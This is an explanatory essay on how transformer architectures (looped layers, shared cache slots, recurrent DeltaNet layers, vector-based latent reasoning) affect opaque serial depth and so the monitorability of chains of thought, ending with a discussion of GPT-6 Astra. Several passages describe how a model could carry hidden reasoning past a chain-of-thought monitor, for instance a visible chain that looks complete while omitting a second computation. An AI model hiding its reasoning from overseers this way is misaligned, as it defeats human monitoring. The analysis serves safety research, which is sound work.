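The same Anthropic study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". So a model can use one recalled fact to look up another within a single forward pass, though it often fails to do so even when it can recall each fact separately.

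Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such failures in six Llama and Pythia models. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it also said "Yoko Ono" when the prompt left out the song. They studied only failures where the model got both facts right when asked separately.

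Their decoder, Patchscopes, copies a hidden state into an unrelated prompt and has the model generate a description of what it represents. Patchscopes decoded the performer from the hidden state at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in the lower layers. It often did so in layers where the logit lens didn't yet rank the name near the top, so a late logit lens reading doesn't mean that the model retrieved the fact late. The final answer appeared at the last word of the prompt, in later layers. Together, decoding and blocking attention between the two words suggested that the information moves from "Imagine" to the last word mostly in the middle layers.

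This order can lead to the failure mentioned earlier, in which the model identifies the first fact only after the layers that could supply the second. To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. They counted a failed question as repaired if any choice of the two layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such choices. By this measure, the method repaired 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. The result shows that running a state through earlier layers again can be enough to correct an answer, but not that every repaired question had failed because the model identified the first fact too late.

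The timing evidence is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the performer first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The performer appeared later in failures in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the other two models. Patchscopes also found the right final answer in 33% to 65% of failures. Either the model had the answer and didn't use it, or the extra layers in the unrelated prompt completed the lookup.

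Writing the first fact solves the timing problem. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the name enters at the first layer and passes through every layer that might hold the second fact. We know this works for the failed questions because the researchers included only questions where the model could complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". Because of that selection, the experiment did not measure how often this works, and a model reasoning on its own would still have to write the right name. Biran and colleagues expect chain of thought to be far more effective than moving hidden states back.

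### How much of the cache the answer needs

A long chain of thought leaves thousands of cached positions behind, and the model may not need them all for the rest of its answer. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *R-KV*, tested how many it can lose. After every 128 new tokens, their method keeps the eight most recent entries and scores the rest by

$$Z_i = 0.1\,I_i - 0.9\,R_i$$

where $I_i$ measures how much attention the latest tokens give to entry $i$, and $R_i$ measures how similar its key is to the others. It then deletes the lowest-scoring entries until the cache fits a fixed budget.

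The second term matters because reasoning models repeat themselves. In one example, a model calculates that three students are leaving a class early and then rechecks this repeatedly. SnapKV, an older method that uses only attention to decide what to keep, retains many of the repetitions because similar passages attend strongly to one another.

The table shows how much of the cache two models needed to match their accuracy with a full cache. Percentages are relative to each model's average output length.

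| Model | Test | Average output, in tokens | Share of cache needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 2,979 | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 15,536 | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 2,833 | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 12,402 | 25% |

For the Llama model, these shares come to 1,024 entries on MATH-500 and 1,536 on AIME. Its AIME outputs were five times as long but needed only 50% more entries. The method deletes nothing from an output that fits the budget, so the MATH-500 figures partly reflect problems with short solutions. With 16% of the cache, the Llama model reached 105% of its full-cache score on AIME. The test has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that pruning improves reasoning.

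Qasim and colleagues found that pruning changed most of the generated tokens, which is consistent with these results. They compared the text token by token, while Cai and colleagues counted correct answers, and a model can write a different solution and still get the answer right.

Pruning tests whether the model still needs an entry, not whether it used that entry earlier, so the pruned 90% of positions may have contributed to the computation. For example, once a model has gone from "17 × 24 = 408" to "408 − 39 = 369", it may be able to continue without the entries for 408, but it couldn't have reached 369 without them.

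The surviving entries also contain results computed at the deleted positions. The model computed the keys and values for "369" while attending to "408", so above the first layer they can include information about "408". If we deleted the same tokens from the text and recomputed the cache, we would get different keys and values. The remaining text alone therefore doesn't determine the pruned cache, although the full text does.

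How much of the cache a model needs may also vary within a chain. *RoCoKV* (2026) describes a method that adjusts how much of the cache it prunes according to how uncertain the model is about its tokens.

Reasoning in separate chunks is a stricter test of how much information the text alone can carry. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) introduces Delethink, a method in which a model reasons for a fixed number of tokens, such as 8,000. The software then clears the context and starts again with a fresh prompt and a short piece of text from the previous chunk, for example its last tokens. The reset discards all cached values. If a model solves a problem over ten chunks, anything the tenth uses from the first nine must be in the prompt or have passed through those short pieces of text.

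A model can clear its context without limiting serial depth if it carries over the latest result. The next chunk can continue from that result, so the longest path still grows with the total number of generated tokens. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes this as separating the depth of reasoning from the length of the context. Clearing the context also reduces parallel work. Attention compares about 3.2 billion pairs of positions in one chain of 80,000 tokens, but about 320 million in total in ten chunks of 8,000, ignoring the carried-over text.

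Delethink uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write what it will need into the text that is kept. Success would show that a short text can be enough, but not that the last lines of an ordinary chain of thought already contain everything the model needs. R-KV requires no training, so its results apply to chains of thought as models normally write them, but it lets the model keep cached values as well as text.

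## Architectures that change how depth grows

In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can return to the first layer only as text. Some newer designs add other routes. For each one, we can work out whether the longest chain of dependent steps between text tokens stays fixed or grows with the length of the text.

### When depth grows with length

Stages are the steps that a model performs at one position, numbered in order. In a standard transformer, the stages are the layers. A layer that runs twice counts as two stages.

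Suppose that a position at stage $k$ can read a state that the previous position produced at stage $j$. Using that state takes one step, and getting from stage $k$ up to stage $j$ takes another $j-k$. The new position now has its own stage-$j$ state, which the next position can read in turn. Each position therefore adds

$$g = j - k + 1$$

steps to the path. In standard attention, layer $k$ reads what layer $k-1$ produced, so $g=0$ and depth stays the same however long the text gets. If a position can read a state from the same stage or a later one, $g$ is at least 1 and depth grows with length.

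A generated token connects the last layer to the first, which makes $g$ equal to the number of layers. But a person can read that token, and opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined, counts only the steps between readable points. A new connection therefore makes opaque serial depth grow with length only if the connection carries something other than readable text.

### Running the same layers again

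A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times on each token, feeding their output back in as input. Loops make each pass deeper, but depth doesn't grow with the length of the text as long as no loop reads what a later loop wrote at an earlier position.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained such a model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). Two layers prepare the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 loops, a token passes through 132 layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later.

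Huginn's developers also trained a twin model that runs the block only once. After each model had trained on 180 billion tokens of text, Huginn solved 9.0% of GSM8K problems with a written chain of thought and the twin solved 1.8%, but Huginn had used far more computation on the same amount of text. By the end of training, at about 800 billion tokens, Huginn solved 34.8% with its full number of loops and 0% with one. These results show that Huginn learned to use its loops, but they don't show that loops are the best use of computing power.

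The number of useful loops depends on the problem. On the harder ARC science questions, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no solved examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra loops to reason about the extra context.

Looping has since reached large commercial models. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) reports that on November 23, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a flagship model with about 750 billion parameters that runs 28 layers twice. Z.ai adapted it from GLM-5, which has 78 layers according to SemiAnalysis's reading of the published configuration. If the 28 layers are among those 78, each token passes through 106 layers, counting repeats, which is 36% more than in GLM-5.

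Each loop produces its own keys and values, so a standard cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains. GLM-5.4 avoids most of this growth because its second pass reuses data from the first and stores new keys and values only for a local window, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*. OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"* likewise describes one shared cache for distant text and separate entries for recent positions.

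If the first pass writes the shared entries, the second pass reads distant states from an earlier stage and recent states from one layer down in its own pass. Neither connection adds steps from one position to the next, so depth is at most 106 layers, however long the text is.

If sharing went in the other direction, with the second pass overwriting the shared entries and the first pass at the next token reading them, each new token would add 28 layers to the longest path. Over 100 tokens, that path would have $106 + 99 \times 28 = 2{,}878$ layers. The press descriptions fit the bounded version, and outsiders should be able to check once Z.ai releases the weights, which it plans to do after further safety work.

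*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes the parallel loop transformer, which uses the bounded arrangement explicitly. Its first loop writes one cache for the whole text, and every later loop reads that cache plus a window of its own recent entries. Each attention head learns how much weight to give the cache and the window.

Reusing early entries raises loss slightly if the model is trained that way. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), reusing the first pass's keys and values raised small models' loss by 0.012 to 0.026, which corresponds to a 1.2% to 2.6% increase in perplexity. Changing the cache after training can hurt performance more. *UpLoop* (2026) tested this in a trained three-loop model with an average benchmark score of 58.07. The score was 58.04 when the third loop reused the second loop's entries, but 55.50 when both later loops reused the first loop's.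 The states had changed a lot between the first two loops and little after that.

Z.ai's own tests suggest that the second pass helps. OhmyNews reports that in an experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, looping raised the score on the AIME 2025 contest from 19.17 to 30.42 while adding about 10% to the training computation. Inc. Russia reports that GLM-5.4 also uses 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, and describes this as moving part of the computation from the written chain into the loops. That may be the reason, but the chains could also be shorter because the model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct.

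Inc. Russia also reports that Z.ai is studying ways to give harder tasks more loops, and that its next model will have more parameters and deeper computation. If the number of loops varies, the maximum matters more for monitoring than the average, because a model would presumably use the most loops on the problems that need the most hidden reasoning.

### Ten loops and five cache slots

Some ways of saving memory do let depth grow. Suppose a model runs ten loops on each token but has only five cache slots per token. Loops 1 through 5 write to slots 1 through 5 in order, and loops 6 through 10 then overwrite those slots in the same order.

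When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 reads the previous token's keys and values from slot 1. These come from loop 6, so they already include the results of five completed loops. The model runs five more loops on the new token before writing its loop-6 entries, and the token after that can start from those.

Each new token therefore adds five loops to the longest path. Over 100 tokens, the path has

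$$10 + 99 \times 5 = 505$$

loops, although no token runs more than ten. With a four-layer block like Huginn's, that makes 2,020 layers instead of 40. The text can be anything, including dots, because the path goes through the cache.

This matches a memory-saving option that Geiping and colleagues tested on Huginn. In their example, the cache has 16 slots, and the 17th loop overwrites the first loop's entry. They point out that early loops can then read the output of later loops at previous tokens, which makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. With 32 loops per token, each token after the first would add 16 loops of depth, for a total of 1,616 over 100 tokens.

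The longer path exists only if the model processes the tokens one at a time. In an ordinary prefill, every position completes loop 1 before any position starts loop 6, so loop 1 can attend only to loop-1 entries. The same text would therefore produce different hidden states depending on whether the model generated it or read it all at once. Dots that the model generates could add more depth than dots typed by the user, which isn't the case in a standard transformer.

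There is no evidence that Huginn makes much use of this path. Geiping and colleagues introduced the sharing after training, so training never rewarded the model for passing results along this path. They found that sharing didn't lower scores on a conversation benchmark. One likely reason is that many tokens settle into a stable state after enough loops, so entries from loops 1 and 17 can be very similar. Where that happens, the longer path carries little new information. Other states kept changing. The state for "3" in one math problem, for example, moved in a repeating orbit. A model trained with shared slots might learn to use them for such cases.

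Huginn can also start each token's first loop from the previous token's final state instead of a random vector. Every loop then adds to the sequential path, so 100 tokens with ten loops each would give a path of 1,000 loops. Geiping and colleagues found that this let the model stop one or two loops earlier on average.

A looped model can also stop looping early on easy tokens. When a later token needs entries from a loop that an earlier token never reached, it reads that token's deepest available entries instead. If loop 25 reads an earlier token's loop-20 entries for this reason, depth doesn't grow with extra tokens, because the entries come from an earlier loop. Depth would grow if loop 1 also read the deepest entries, so "use the latest state" is too imprecise to determine the model's depth.

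### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer keeps a running state and updates it at each token, instead of storing separate keys and values for every position. Each update uses the same layer's state from the previous token, so each token adds one sequential step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give such a network an opaque depth of $O((L+T)\log D)$ for $L$ layers, $T$ tokens and hidden states with $D$ numbers. With 50 layers and 100,000 tokens, nearly all of the depth comes from the tokens.

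But some recurrent layers have a shortcut. DeltaNet, a recurrent design that several new models use in modified form, keeps a matrix $S$ that links keys to values. At token $t$ it updates the matrix by

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the update. The first term removes some of what the matrix held under that key, and the second writes the new value there.

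This update multiplies the old state by one matrix and adds another, and neither matrix depends on the state, so two successive updates combine into one of the same form. With single numbers in place of matrices, if one token changes $s$ to $0.5s+2$ and the next changes $s$ to $0.8s+1$, the two together change it to $0.4s+2.6$. A computer can work this out without knowing $s$, so it can combine updates in neighboring pairs, then combine the results, as with the lists of permutations. For 131,072 tokens this takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 steps.

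Older recurrent networks usually apply a nonlinear function to their state at every token. No general method is known for merging two such steps into one, so their depth can grow in proportion to the text. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonable circuit, so the path count through a diagram gives only an upper limit. For DeltaNet, that circuit is much shallower than the computation the software normally runs.

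Redwood Research therefore considers that DeltaNet and the related Mamba design increase depth moderately. Kimi K3, a large open model, uses a DeltaNet variant called Kimi Delta Attention. So does Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 34 of these layers and 11 attention layers, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Redwood Research considers Kimi K3 somewhat more worrying for monitoring than an ordinary transformer of its size, but probably less so than one that reached the same depth with more layers.

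### Vectors and new symbols in place of words

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, removes the text between reasoning steps. The model feeds its final hidden state into the first layer as the next input, without choosing a token. Each reasoning step still adds a full pass, just as a generated token does. If we treat these hidden states as unreadable, 1,000 steps make the opaque depth 1,000 times that of a single pass.

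The vector can carry much more information than a word, such as several possible continuations at once. Choosing a token interrupts the gradients used to update the network's weights, but a vector lets them flow from a later reasoning step back to an earlier one. Training can therefore directly shape the vector into whatever representation is most useful to the next step, even if it doesn't resemble language.

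"Soft tokens" stay closer to ordinary text. If a model gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.4, its next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "3" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "4". Unlike a sampled token, this mixture preserves how close the two probabilities were. Redwood Research assigns soft tokens the same growth in depth as Coconut, because no text in ordinary training produces such an input and the mixture has no clear meaning in words.

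Abstract chain of thought, the method in *Thinking Without Words*, uses new tokens that have no ordinary meaning but add depth just as words do. Opaque depth grows with the number of steps only if we count these tokens as unreadable.

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines the two routes by writing ordinary tokens while also passing a vector from each step to the next. According to Redwood Research, the vector can carry results through the whole context, so opaque depth grows with every token even if all the visible text is good English. A chain of thought could therefore look complete while omitting a long second computation.

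Longer-term memory creates the same problem between conversations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't bound a model's depth from the number of layers and tokens alone if it stores vectors, reads them in a later query, processes them further and writes them back. Opaque depth doesn't increase when the memories are text, when a written summary replaces a long context, or when several agents exchange messages in words.

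Test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights while it works on a problem, also lets information pass from later layers to earlier ones. Redwood Research counts each adjustment toward opaque depth, but considers simple versions less worrying than Coconut. It worries more about versions in which a second training process optimizes how useful the adjustments are, because that process could learn to store reasoning in the weights.

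### Measuring depth between pieces of text

To compare such designs, Redwood Research defines a version of opaque serial depth that treats only certain text as readable. It sets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every token gets its meaning from that training, or is a marker with a clear function.
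- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, and later steps don't send gradients back through them.

The measure is then the greatest depth between outputs that meet these conditions. Its circuits differ slightly from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can therefore do what takes several gates in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, such as multiplying two inputs by fixed weights and adding the results.

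For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. Most of the depth comes from sums. Each layer has four sums whose size depends on the width of the hidden state, and one over the text. The 17 covers the size of an attention head (7, for 128 dimensions), the wider middle of the feed-forward block (2), and the remaining operations (8).

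Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per hidden state and a context window of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives a depth of $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. Redwood Research's detailed calculation gives 1,954, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules give 4,490, so depths can be compared only if they are calculated under the same rules. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeded 17,000. A model of Gemma's size that reasoned for 1,000 steps using vectors instead of text would have a depth of about two million.

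In standard designs, this depth increases slowly. Among open models, it has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Redwood Research estimates that depth will grow 22% a year if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the 36% increase in layers in GLM-5.4 equals about a year and a half of growth, and doubling depth by running a whole model twice equals three to four years.

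The measure can also flag harmless computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes about 100 steps, which adds 12,200 steps in total. But each run works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't be doing hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests a better measure might weight a path by the amount of computation along it.

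### Which states count as readable

Redwood Research's conditions concern how developers built and trained a model, not whether anyone can follow its chain of thought. The measure stays low even if ordinary reinforcement learning makes the text unreadable. Redwood Research chose this deliberately so that a company could calculate the depth before training a model. Requiring readable text would bring the measure closer to what matters for monitoring, but companies couldn't calculate it in advance. It would also give them a reason to train chains of thought to look clear, which could make the text more misleading.

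Redwood Research also considers a simpler rule, under which any step that passes on only a small number of bits would count as readable. The two rules disagree about some designs:

| What passes between reasoning steps | Depth under the text-based rule | Depth if any small output counts |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary tokens, readable or garbled | low | low |
| new tokens without ordinary meaning | high | low |
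| a whole draft of text, revised all at once | low | high |
| hidden-state vectors | high | high |

The third row describes text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise many tokens in parallel. The text-based rule classifies them as low-depth because each draft consists of ordinary tokens. Redwood Research still expects their reasoning to be harder to follow than a chain of thought, since the drafts may look garbled and change everywhere at once. Low depth under this rule therefore doesn't guarantee that people can monitor the model.

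Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave more room for judgment, suggesting that we test whether people can use a state to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or ask what training optimized the state to do. Under the first test, a vector might count as readable if a decoder such as the logit lens worked well enough. They don't decide whether Coconut's vectors are readable, but assume for their calculation that the vectors are not.

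That seems the safer assumption. Decoders have recovered single facts from hidden states, such as atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, but the states may contain more than the decoders found. Redwood Research describes a harder case, in which one network translates each vector into a long passage of English and another translates it back. If the passage preserves the vector almost perfectly, the model can reason exactly as it would with vectors, and the English may be only a code for them. The text-based rule excludes this case because training has turned the words into a different kind of data.

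### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions mattered in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some reporting suggested uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Both could be true. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a model that ran 60 layers three times would have a depth of 180 and still fit Pachocki's description. Redwood Research points out that the models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could therefore be two or three times as deep as those models.

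OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Astra has loops, how many there are, or which cached states they can read. Pachocki also didn't say whether "depth" covers one token or a whole response. For the model with ten loops and five slots, the depth would be 10 loops for one token and 505 for a whole response. If he meant every path between text tokens, including paths through the cache, his statement rules out that kind of growth. A computation graph would arguably include all those paths, but he didn't say so explicitly.

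LatentMathBench, a small independent benchmark, is meant to measure the ability directly. Each prompt lists the starting values of a few variables and a series of updates, and the model must reply with only the final value of one variable. For example, with $a=8$, $b=9$, $c=2$ and $d=3$, the updates $b=b-d$, $d=a+1$, $b=b-c$ and $c=d-b$ give 6, 9, 4 and 5. After each update, the prompt has a placeholder where the model could work out the new value internally. The benchmark's author checked that the counted answers used no reasoning tokens.

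Astra reached 50% accuracy on lists about four times as long as the next-best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could handle, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The author then found that on some long but simple lists, Astra could use statistical tricks to predict the result without performing every step. Two new versions of the test make such tricks harder. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. All models did worse on them, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

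This is evidence that Astra can do unusually long calculations without writing, which agrees with the high estimates of its time horizon without written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the architecture. Swaps are permutations, which a network can combine in pairs. In the small models that He and colleagues trained on permutations without a chain of thought, each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the length they could handle. Those models trained on a single task, so the ratio may not carry over to Astra, but a three- or fourfold lead doesn't require depth that grows with the text. Better training could also explain part of the lead.

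Overwritten cache slots are an especially unlikely explanation for this result. LatentMathBench puts all the updates in the prompt, so the model must do nearly all the work before it generates anything. If OpenAI's servers process the prompt in parallel, as servers normally do, early loops can't read the output of later loops. A more informative test would compare filler tokens that the model generates one at a time with identical filler in the prompt. A large advantage for generated filler would suggest a hidden route through the cache, provided the model wrote the same tokens for every problem.

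According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's system card also reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The cause is unknown. Redwood Research considers greater depth a plausible contributor, but training can also change what a model writes, and current frontier models seem to have considerable control over their chains of thought. Redwood Research suggests that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way for both. OpenAI could then resolve part of the uncertainty without publishing Astra's design.
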